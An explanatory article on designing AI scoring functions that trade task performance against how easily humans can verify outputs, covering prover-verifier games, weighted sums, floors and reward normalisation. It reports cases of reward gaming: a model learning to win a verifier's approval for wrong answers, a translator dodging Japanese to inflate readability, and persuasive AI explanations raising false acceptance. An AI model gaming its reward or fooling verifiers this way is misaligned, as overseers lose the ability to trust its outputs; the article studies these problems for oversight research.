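# Weighting task performance against ease of human verification in scoring functions for AI systems

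## What the score measures: doing the task and being easy to check

A scoring function assigns a number to an AI system or to one of its outputs, and developers use training or selection to try to raise that number. Many scoring functions measure only whether results are correct. Some also measure how easily a person can tell whether a result is correct. Correctness and ease of checking can conflict, and whoever writes the scoring function then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

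Suppose a hospital pharmacy is choosing between two systems for calculating doses. System A gets 95 doses in 100 right, but its working is so compressed that no pharmacist can follow it. System B gets 90 right and sets out each step, so a pharmacist can check a dose in a minute. With A, the pharmacist can't identify the five wrong doses, so she uses all 100. With B, suppose she catches eight of the ten wrong doses and mistakenly rejects two right ones. She then uses 88 right doses and two wrong ones, and recalculates the other ten herself. System A is more accurate, but fewer errors reach patients with system B, which requires 100 minutes of checking plus the time to recalculate ten doses. Which system the pharmacy should prefer depends mainly on how serious a wrong dose is. A score that counts only correct doses ranks A higher without taking that into account.

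Task performance, in this example 95 against 90, is how often or how well a system does the task, judged against the truth where somebody knows it. Ease of verification is how accurately, and with how little effort, a verifier (the person or model judging the output) can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations help people make better decisions to the extent that they allow this kind of check. A path drawn through a maze allows it because anyone can trace the path. A list of the factors that weighed most in a recommendation may occasionally expose an absurd reason, but it usually doesn't let the reader tell whether the recommendation is right.

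### Where the score acts

Scoring functions are widely used in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The model attempts a task, the scoring function gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that attempts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The reward is easy to produce for the board game Go, because the rules determine who won. It is hard to produce for a text summary. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains that readers differ on what makes a summary good, so nobody can write down a clear test of success.

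This process does not protect properties that the reward leaves out. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded a language model at OpenAI solely for reaching the right answer to school mathematics problems. The model became good at the problems, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. They were no longer legible, meaning that a verifier could not follow the reasoning well enough to spot errors. Training for legibility as well reduces accuracy, a loss called the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problems and another explain the solutions.

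A score can also affect what users see after training, without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, the system produces n answers to the same question, the scoring function rates them all, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. Kirchner and colleagues drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem for a test of this kind. If the scoring function has a weakness, a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that exploits it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that, for tasks with no exact check, picking the highest-rated answer raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee correctness.

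Finally, a buyer can score whole systems to choose between them, or a developer can score a system before releasing it. Here it matters a good deal whether the score includes ease of verification. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models on five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Other language models served as raters, judging each answer first on its own and then with the answering model's written justification. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification. Each model's score was the average of the raters' accuracy with the justification in the four groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, because raters found wrong answers harder to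 catch when a stronger model had written them.

Some of that may be an artefact, because a strong model's remaining errors fall on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting by the rater's unaided verdict removes only part of this difference in difficulty. The raters were also machines, although a check against 19 students found moderate agreement. Still, a buyer who ranked those seven models by accuracy alone would not have known that the ranking by checkability was roughly the reverse.

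### Three measures, and what acceptance leaves out

One way to measure ease of verification is to give verifiers a time limit and count how often they judge correctly. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution and showed them equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The limit matters because a competent checker with an hour can ignore the solution and solve the problem from scratch, and the result then reflects the checker's ability more than the solution's clarity.

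Another measure is the time a verifier needs to reach a correct verdict. It is risky on its own, because a verifier can save time by accepting outputs without checking them. The score therefore also needs the false acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that a verifier accepts. Overall accuracy can hide a high false acceptance rate when most of the answers are right. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked at models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

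Computer scientists have an older vocabulary for the two kinds of error, taken from the theory of interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a powerful prover that makes a claim and a weaker verifier that questions it before deciding whether to accept. Completeness means the verifier accepts correct outputs, and soundness means it rejects incorrect ones. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

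Kirchner and colleagues define completeness and soundness strictly. Completeness requires the honest prover to always be right and the verifier to always accept its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model class, including provers that try to deceive it. This is more demanding than a low false acceptance rate, which is an average over the wrong outputs in a sample. No human or neural network meets the strict standard, so in their experiments Kirchner and colleagues settled for high acceptance of correct solutions and a low false acceptance rate under a limited amount of deliberate attack.

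Convincingness is how likely a verifier is to accept an output, whether or not it is correct. It differs from both task performance and ease of checking, and an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows how large the difference can be. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. The counts below are calculated from the published averages, scaled to 100 answers and rounded.

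| What the verifier saw | Correct answers accepted (of 70) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted (of 100) | Right verdicts (of 100) | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 64 | 8 | 72 | 86 | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 59 | 6 | 65 | 83 | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 69 | 18 | 87 | 81 | 25.4 |

The AI explanation is by far the best of these aids when judged by acceptance, and it is also the fastest. But people who read it accepted 18 of the 30 wrong answers (60%), compared with roughly 27% for the full article and 20% for the paragraphs. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the differences in catching wrong answers were large and clearly significant. People who read the paragraphs also rejected more correct answers.

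A little algebra makes the distinction exact. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, C the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and F the false acceptance rate. Then:

convincingness = pC + (1 − p)F

verifier accuracy = pC + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The two expressions differ only in the final factor. When F goes up, convincingness goes up and the verifier's accuracy goes down. A system rewarded for acceptance can therefore gain by getting more correct answers accepted, as its designers hoped, or by getting more wrong ones accepted. Verifier accuracy can also be misleading. If a system is right 90% of the time, Zhu and colleagues point out, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. They therefore gave wrong answers as much weight as right ones in their measure, however few wrong answers there were.

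The study's design qualifies the CSIRO result. The researchers instructed the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, and told participants that a different AI would check it. They generated the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible errors. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. The three groups judged answers about short facts, such as where a study took place, about equally well, but readers of the AI explanation did worse than readers of the full article on lists and summaries.

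### Why checking deserves a place in the score

Ease of verification would hardly matter if the truth were available whenever somebody used an AI system, because a program could compare each output with the truth and discard the failures. Developers often do have the truth during training, since school mathematics problems come with an answer key and software comes with tests. Wei claims in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He is referring to tasks with an agreed truth and checks that are fast, reliable and easy to run in bulk.

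Verifiability in Wei's sense depends on the task and on having an answer key. The problems that Kirchner and colleagues used were verifiable in this sense, but the solutions still became unreadable. Someone who later asks the model a new question has no answer key and must judge the answer from the output.

A sufficiently accurate system needs no checking if its errors do little harm, and people use pocket calculators this way. When errors can do serious harm, accuracy is less reassuring. Developers measure it on questions with known answers, so a user can learn from the figure roughly how often the system errs, but not which of today's answers is wrong. Showing the system's reasoning may not help people check its answers, either. The 19 students in the study by Zhu and colleagues judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the model's justification and 80.9% of the time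 with it. The sample is too small to make much of the drop, but providing written reasoning is plainly no substitute for measuring whether it helps people check.

The approach relies on checking an answer being less work than producing one, which is often true. Solving a Sudoku takes trial and error among many possibilities, while checking a completed grid only means reading through its rows, columns and boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that anyone with a verifier already has a generator of sorts, because they can propose candidates and test each one, so the gap between the two is the work of searching. Whether that search can always be avoided is essentially the open question of whether P equals NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two differ. Psychologists have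 found a similar asymmetry in human memory, where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites this as a forerunner.

Evidence from current models is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics, step by step. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. But a model that approved every step would score exactly its own success rate, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than blind approval.

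Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei mentions fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a new diet works, which takes years, much longer than proposing one. (Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do.) *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general reason why checking can be harder: when many answers are correct, a producer needs only one and may choose an easy one, while a verifier has to judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method exists for deciding whether an arbitrary program stops.

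Deception makes checking even harder. *Oversight* observes that a verifier must rule out every hole to certify software as secure, while an attacker needs to find only one.

These reversals are arguably the best reason to include ease of verification in the score. A verifier who cannot judge every program can still send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a plainer one. Some correct outputs to a task are much easier to check than others, but they all get the same score if only correctness is rewarded.

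### Proxies, and three ways to combine the properties

Ease of verification can enter a formula only through a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is really wanted. A contractor's accuracy when judging a solution in 45 seconds is a proxy for how well an expert would review it at work. Kirchner and colleagues used a small language model as a proxy for the contractors during training, because asking people about every output would have been too slow. Task performance is also a proxy whenever it is measured on a fixed set of test questions.

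Every proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that used to track something well tends to stop tracking it once people try to raise the measure for its own sake. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by rewarding a model only with the small verifier's rating, until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. The model had found ways to earn high ratings for wrong answers. When they retrained the verifier on those failures and started again, the model's accuracy generally took longer to collapse. Theorists have since modelled when such failures are unavoidable. In practice, if a proxy for ease of verification rises with convincingness, optimizing hard for it will make solutions more convincing, but not necessarily easier to check.

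After measuring each property, the designer has to combine the two measures. A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a fixed number and adds the results, so a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other, at a rate set by the weights. A gate is a condition that must hold before any other part of the score counts. In one version of their reward, Kirchner and colleagues gave an honest solution the verifier's rating if its answer was correct and a flat penalty of −2 if it was not. With a floor, the designer sets a minimum for one property and maximises the other among the systems that meet it. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy rules out any system whose wrong doses its staff miss more than a quarter of the time, then buys the most accurate of the rest, which is system B.

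## How the weights decide the outcome, and how they can be set

A weighted sum looks like a way to reach a compromise between performance and ease of verification, but it often selects an extreme. With one weight w between 0 and 1, the score is:

S = wP + (1 − w)V

P is task performance and V is ease of verification, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer has three candidate systems, A, B and C (unrelated to the two in the pharmacy example). To measure V, the developer asks people to judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, then rescales their accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. All the figures are invented.

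| System | P | V | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.684 | S at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

C wins at every performance weight w below 0.684, and A wins at every weight above it. At 0.684, A's advantage in performance, 0.30w, equals C's advantage in ease of verification, 0.65(1 − w). B never wins, because it beats A only when w is below 0.625 and beats C only when w is above 0.745. This holds even though neither rival dominates B, since A is harder to check and C performs worse.

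A floor on V can select an option like B, which no value of w can do. If the developer requires V to be at least 0.5 and then takes the highest P, A drops out and B beats C by 0.72 to 0.60.

### The shape of the frontier

A plot of the systems, with P on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical, shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the line moves outwards as the score rises. The last point it touches has the highest score and always lies on the convex hull, which is the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points. B lies inside the band. On the straight line from A to C, a system with B's performance would have a V of 0.69, but B has only 0.60. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, calls points like A and C "supported" and points like B unsupported.

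When a developer can make many small adjustments, the frontier is closer to a curve, and the effect of the weight depends on how the curve bends. If it bulges outwards, the developer can shift the balance between P and V smoothly by changing the weight. On the quarter circle where P² + V² = 1, for instance, a weight of 0.5 on P selects P and V of 0.71 each, and a weight of 0.6 selects P = 0.83 and V = 0.55.

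On a straight frontier such as V = 1 − P, a small change in w, the weight on performance, can move the highest score from one end of the line to the other. At w = 0.49 the highest-scoring system is perfectly checkable but never gets the task right, and at w = 0.51 it performs perfectly but nobody can check it. At w = 0.5 every system on the line ties.

If the frontier bends inwards, a weighted sum can select only its two ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore treats weighted sums as risky when nobody knows the frontier's shape beforehand. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit. The usual shortcut is to minimise cos x + c sin x for a fixed penalty c. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates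 the limit, while any c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. No value of c produces the right answer, which lies in between. The designer can't simply check whether a frontier bends inwards near the desired level, because that would mean solving the original problem first.

Other formulas, such as Chebyshev scoring, can reach the points that a weighted sum misses, and *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses Chebyshev scoring for this reason. It multiplies each property's shortfall from the ideal by a weight and takes the larger result as the system's score, so the lowest score wins. With an ideal of 1 for both properties, and weights of 0.6 on performance and 0.4 on ease of verification, A scores 0.28, C scores 0.24 and B wins with 0.17. The drawback is that improving the property with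 the smaller weighted shortfall doesn't change the score. If A became flawless at the task, it would still score 0.28.

### Weights need units

Suppose a second developer uses the verifiers' raw accuracy without rescaling it, which gives 0.65 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.975 for C. The gaps in V between the systems are then half as large, so the switch from C to A moves from w = 0.684 to w = 0.52. A weight of 0.6 now selects A instead of C, even though the systems and the people checking them are the same.

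Readers therefore can't tell from a weight alone how much its author cares about verification. Ramirez and colleagues argue that any penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units, so it has no obvious starting value, and a good value rarely carries over to another task. A floor also has to change with the units (0.5 on the rescaled measure is 75% raw accuracy), but anyone can see what level it requires.

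The usual remedy is to put the measures on comparable scales first. Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs, recommends dividing each measure by its starting value, so that all of them begin at 1.0. This stops a measure with no upper limit from dominating one that runs from 0 to 1, but it also changes the measures' relative weight. If the starting system scores 0.6 on task performance (P) and 0.3 on ease of verification (V), then under equal weights each point of V counts as much as two points of P, only because the system started out hard to check.

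Some designers add their terms with equal weights. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split sentences into small claims that a fact-checking model could test one by one. The reward was the sum of three equally weighted scores, each from 0 to 1: one for correct formatting, one for claims that led the fact-checker to the right verdict, and one from a checklist that another language model filled in. The trained model supported more accurate fact-checking than the prompted methods in the comparison, so equal weights can be good enough. Other designers set unequal weights by hand, such as the 0.76 and 0.24 in an olympiad-proof system discussed later.

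### How training changes the effective weights

Equal weights on equal scales don't guarantee equal influence, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards again. Many recent systems, including the one Magomere and colleagues built, use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the scoring function gives each a total. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each total, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes similar answers.

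Subtracting the average removes anything the answers have in common, so if all the answers to a question are equally easy to check, ease of verification contributes nothing to training on that question, whatever its weight. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to be wary of simply adding a reward for good reasoning.

A reward that varies a lot between answers also has more influence than one that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO. When rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost entirely determines the advantage.

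Their translation experiment shows what this can do when one of the rewards is for readability. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, rewarding both accuracy and readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judging model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. The damage isn't always this bad. Another model also lost accuracy under the same training but still beat its untrained version in 66% of comparisons.

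Ichihara and colleagues fixed the problem by normalising each reward separately before adding them. The Llama model's accuracy score ended at 0.66 and its readability score at 0.69, and the judging model chose its translations 68.8% of the time. Halving the scale of V would make no difference under this method, because the division in the normalisation step cancels it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, also normalises the rewards separately, but for a different reason: GRPO loses information when it combines them. When two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one answer earns neither, GRPO gives the same training signal whether the other earns one reward or both. Normalising the rewards separately doubles the signal when the other answer earns both. In the paper's tests, GDPO generally gave better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code.

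However, separate normalisation divides each weight by the spread of its reward, so a one-point difference in V counts for more on some questions than on others. If a group's answers have nearly identical values of V, the division magnifies the tiny differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. When V comes from hurried human judges or a small verifier model, many of those differences will be noise.

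Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result for GDPO in *DVAO*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, giving equal weight to correctness and to staying under a length limit. With a plain weighted sum, the model averaged 39.0% correct across five sets of problems. With GDPO it averaged 13.4%, below its 25.8% before training, although 97.8% of its answers were within the limit. On tool use, GDPO did slightly better than the plain sum. Normalising the rewards separately probably doesn't explain the failure in mathematics on its own, because a variant that did this but skipped GDPO's final rescaling across the whole batch of questions scored 38.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the rescaling made training more stable.

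Jiang and colleagues instead propose multiplying each weight by the spread of its reward. This cancels the division and restores the plain weighted sum, apart from one factor shared by every answer in the group. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weighted sum and changes only the shared divisor. Both papers report better results than GRPO. Under either method, the designer's original weights determine how the answers to a question compare with one another, so the choice of units matters again.

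No normalisation corrects for some rewards being easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model with rewards for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then lowered the weight on length. Cutting it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a hard mathematics competition by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Keeping answers short was so much easier than getting them right that the model learned it first at almost any weight.

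Liu and colleagues got better results when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. Lowering the reward's weight then relaxed the length limit steadily. Even at full weight, this condition raised GDPO's accuracy on the competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A reward for ease of verification would probably also need to depend on correctness wherever a tidy layout is easier to learn than a correct solution.

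Which reward is easy depends on the task. In *SAW* (2026), a study of tool use, the correctness reward levelled off early under equal weights while the formatting reward was still changing. Methods of this kind change the weights during training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the weight of rewards that the model already earns reliably.

### Deriving a weight from the stakes

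A designer who knows roughly what an error costs can work out how much verification is worth. Let p be the chance that an output is correct and d the chance that a check catches an error. Let G be the gain from a correct output, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. The expected value of one output is then:

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

The formula is a simplification, and the numbers here are illustrative rather than taken from a study. A terse system is correct 95% of the time, but a check catches only 40% of its errors. A system that explains its work is correct 90% of the time, and a check catches 90% of its errors. With G = 10 and c = 0.5, the terse system is worth 9 − 0.03L and the system that explains its work is worth 8.5 − 0.01L, so the second is better once L exceeds 25. Skipping the check saves c but lets every error through.

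| Option | Value at L = 10 | Value at L = 25 | Value at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse system, unchecked | 9.0 | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| Terse system, checked | 8.7 | 8.25 | 6.0 |
| Explained system, unchecked | 8.0 | 6.5 | −1.0 |
| Explained system, checked | 8.4 | 8.25 | 7.5 |

With these numbers, checking the terse system is never the single best option. It is best to use the terse system and trust it when the loss is below 25, and to use the explained system and check it when the loss is above 25. All three options are equally good at exactly 25 only because of the figures chosen, but sudden switches of this kind are common. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a more detailed model in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. They show that a very small difference in the worker's ability to check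 can change whether it is best to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

The weight on performance can be derived from how expected value changes with p and d. A small increase in p adds G + (1 − d)L per unit to expected value, and a small increase in d adds (1 − p)L per unit. If V is d, the weight w should be the first amount divided by the sum of the two. With L = 100, the amounts are 20 and 10 for the explained system, which gives w = 0.67, and 70 and 5 for the terse system, which gives w = 0.93. The stakes are the same, but the weights differ because better checking adds less when there are fewer errors to catch, and better performance adds more when checks miss most errors.

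This can lead to a bad choice. A designer who started from the terse system and used w = 0.93 would score it at 0.91 and the explained system at 0.90. The designer would then keep the terse system, although at L = 100 it is worth 1.5 less per output than the explained one. Calculating the expected values directly is a safer way to choose between finished systems. A weight derived from stakes is suitable only for small changes to a particular system, and the designer has to recalculate it as the system improves.

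The formula also leaves out factors that could change the answer. People sometimes reject correct outputs. If they rejected 2% of the explained system's correct outputs and none of the terse system's, the break-even loss would rise from 25 to 34. Explained outputs may also take longer to read. In the model by Huang and colleagues, checking takes the worker effort, while the institution has its own, possibly larger, loss from a mistake, so the worker may also sensibly check less than the institution would like. A value of d measured in a study with attentive participants would then be too high.

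### Asking people, or tuning

Often nobody can put a number on L. The simplest alternative is to ask the people who will use the system how much each objective matters. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) describes weights this way, as the designer's statement of each objective's importance. But importance has no units, so someone who says that performance matters twice as much as checkability has not specified whether V is raw or rescaled accuracy, and that choice alone can reverse the result.

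It's better to ask about a specific trade. If a pharmacist would give up three percentage points of accuracy to catch ten more errors in every hundred, then 0.03w = 0.10(1 − w), so w is about 0.77. Rule lists, discussed later, use a similar trade for each extra rule. The method assumes that she would accept the same trade everywhere, but the stakes calculation suggests she shouldn't. Different people will also give different answers, and averaging them may produce a weight that suits none of them.

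Some people will say that performance should always come first and that ease of verification should only break ties. Google Cloud gives a method for scoring tie-breakers, using the example of a program that plays matches. The score is the number of matches won plus the share of points scored, with the share multiplied by a weight below 1 so that no number of points can outweigh a win. This works because wins come in whole numbers. When performance can differ by any amount, however small, no fixed weight can ensure that the second measure only breaks ties.

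Developers can also tune the weight by training with several values, testing each resulting model on held-out data, and keeping the one they like best. Jiang and colleagues tried accuracy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Applied to A, B and C, the same five weights would select C three times and A twice, so five training runs would produce two distinct options. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) describes a related problem, in which evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points on the frontier.

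Tuning also takes a lot of computation, since each attempt is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a neural network's connections. In another test, they wanted a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude and none hit the target, although they accept that a finer search might have found one that did.

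Tuning also needs a standard for deciding which run is best. A new round of human checking is a real test, but a developer who reuses the proxy from training may just be picking the run that exploited it most successfully.

### Holding a floor during training

The designer can set a floor for ease of verification (V) and let an algorithm find the weight that meets it. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the system is trained to increase P + λ(V − floor). After each batch of outputs, the algorithm compares the average V with the floor. It raises λ if the average is too low, so that ease of verification counts for more in the next batch. When the average is above the floor, it lowers λ, though never below zero, and performance counts for more.

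Kancheti and colleagues used this method on models that answer questions about where things are in images. In models trained mainly for correct answers, about a quarter of the written reasoning contradicted the answer that followed it. Adding a reward for consistency reduced the contradictions but lowered accuracy, and multiplying the rewards made both consistency and accuracy worse. They then set minimum levels for consistency and for how accurately the reasoning described the image. Contradictions fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy rose above that of the ordinary training method. They had to measure consistency only on correct answers, because otherwise the model could have met the minimum with wrong answers that matched their reasoning.

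Consistency is only one part of being easy to check, and a language model judged it. Reasoning that misdescribes the image still counts as consistent if it matches its own wrong conclusion, so Kancheti and colleagues needed the separate floors on how accurately the reasoning describes the image.

A floor of this kind usually applies to an average. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the limit is on an expected total and individual attempts can violate it. Suppose a model could answer 69% of questions in A's style and 31% in C's. Its average V would be 0.50, exactly at the floor, and its average performance of 0.81 would beat B's 0.72, but more than two-thirds of its outputs would be as hard to check as A's. A designer who needs each output to be checkable has to apply the condition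 to each output, as a gate.

The same example shows how the multiplier can fail to settle. While λ is below 0.46, A has the highest value and its V is under the floor, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.46, C has the highest value and its V is far above the floor, so λ falls again. The algorithm alternates between A and C and never chooses B. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method also fails to settle in their cos x problem. When they added a correction that damps the changes in λ, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested. In the classifier test, where no fixed penalty had worked, the plain method hit the 70% target for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

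They also argue that a floor discourages designers from quietly weakening a requirement, because lowering a floor from 0.5 to 0.4 plainly relaxes it, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. However, a model that meets the floor on its training data may miss it on new data, and some floors are impossible to meet (a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign of this). Ramirez and colleagues themselves prefer ordinary penalties for soft preferences and for proxies that have no clear threshold. Many measures of ease of verification are proxies of this kind. A pharmacy can defend the requirement that staff must catch three-quarters of wrong doses, but a minimum of 0.5 on a readability formula is arbitrary, however strictly it is enforced.

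### Showing the frontier to a decision-maker

The last option is to leave the weights unset, build several systems and show someone the trade-offs. AlphaEvolve can keep a running record of the frontier across all its measures, although Google Cloud suggests starting with a single score because it is easier to debug. A buyer comparing A, B and C could quickly choose B without needing to understand weights.

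But the buyer can only choose from the systems the developer built. If the developer found the candidates by sweeping weights in a weighted sum, B won't be among them, and A and C will look like the only options. Setting floors at several levels, or using Chebyshev scoring, would produce systems like B but would require more training runs. The approach also assumes that the buyer understands the stakes and can trust the measurements. If V comes from 20 people judging a few dozen outputs each, the difference between two neighbouring systems may be due to chance.

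Showing the frontier also comes too late to guide training. A training run can involve millions of outputs, and each needs a score immediately, so someone still has to write a scoring function before there is a frontier to show.

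## What theory predicts when a property is left out or underweighted

A developer who rewards only correct answers gives ease of verification a weight of zero. Economists and AI researchers have both modelled how unrewarded properties decline. In their models, all properties draw on the same limited resource, so improving the rewarded ones eventually takes resources from the rest.

### Properties the score ignores

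*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes. A person's utility U goes up whenever any attribute goes up. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and every attribute uses some of the available resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person can't change the world directly, so she gives an AI system a proxy utility function to raise. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and the system changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

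Their first theorem is that, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't yet show that the person ends up worse off. If the missing attributes can't fall far, the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. The second theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to or below a given level u, however low. First, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some missing attribute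 must be able to fall far enough.

The proof starts with the set of all possible states with utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise the proxy score further by taking a little more from a missing attribute and giving it to a counted one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where utility is below u. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that avoids the loss.

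When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact under some technical assumptions.

The second condition is harder to meet for ease of verification, which has something close to a natural minimum, the point at which a verifier is only guessing. The harm from omitting it then depends on how bad it is to use outputs that nobody can check. The assumption of a shared resource is also open to doubt. If writing out clear steps helps a model reach the right answer, training for correctness may improve clarity for a while. But Kirchner and colleagues got unreadable solutions when they rewarded correctness alone, which suggests that developers can't count on this.

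### From no weight to a small weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, none of which can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four are 5.

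Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Full optimisation raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, leaving utility at 14.1.

The theorems concern attributes that the proxy omits, not attributes with small weights. The calculation below is an extension that doesn't appear in the paper. It gives revenue and engagement quality a weight of 1 in the proxy, and diversity and well-being a weight of w. The proxy is highest when the attributes are in proportion to their weights, which gives a utility of:

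U = 20(1 + w) / √(2 + 2w²)

| Weight w on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 |

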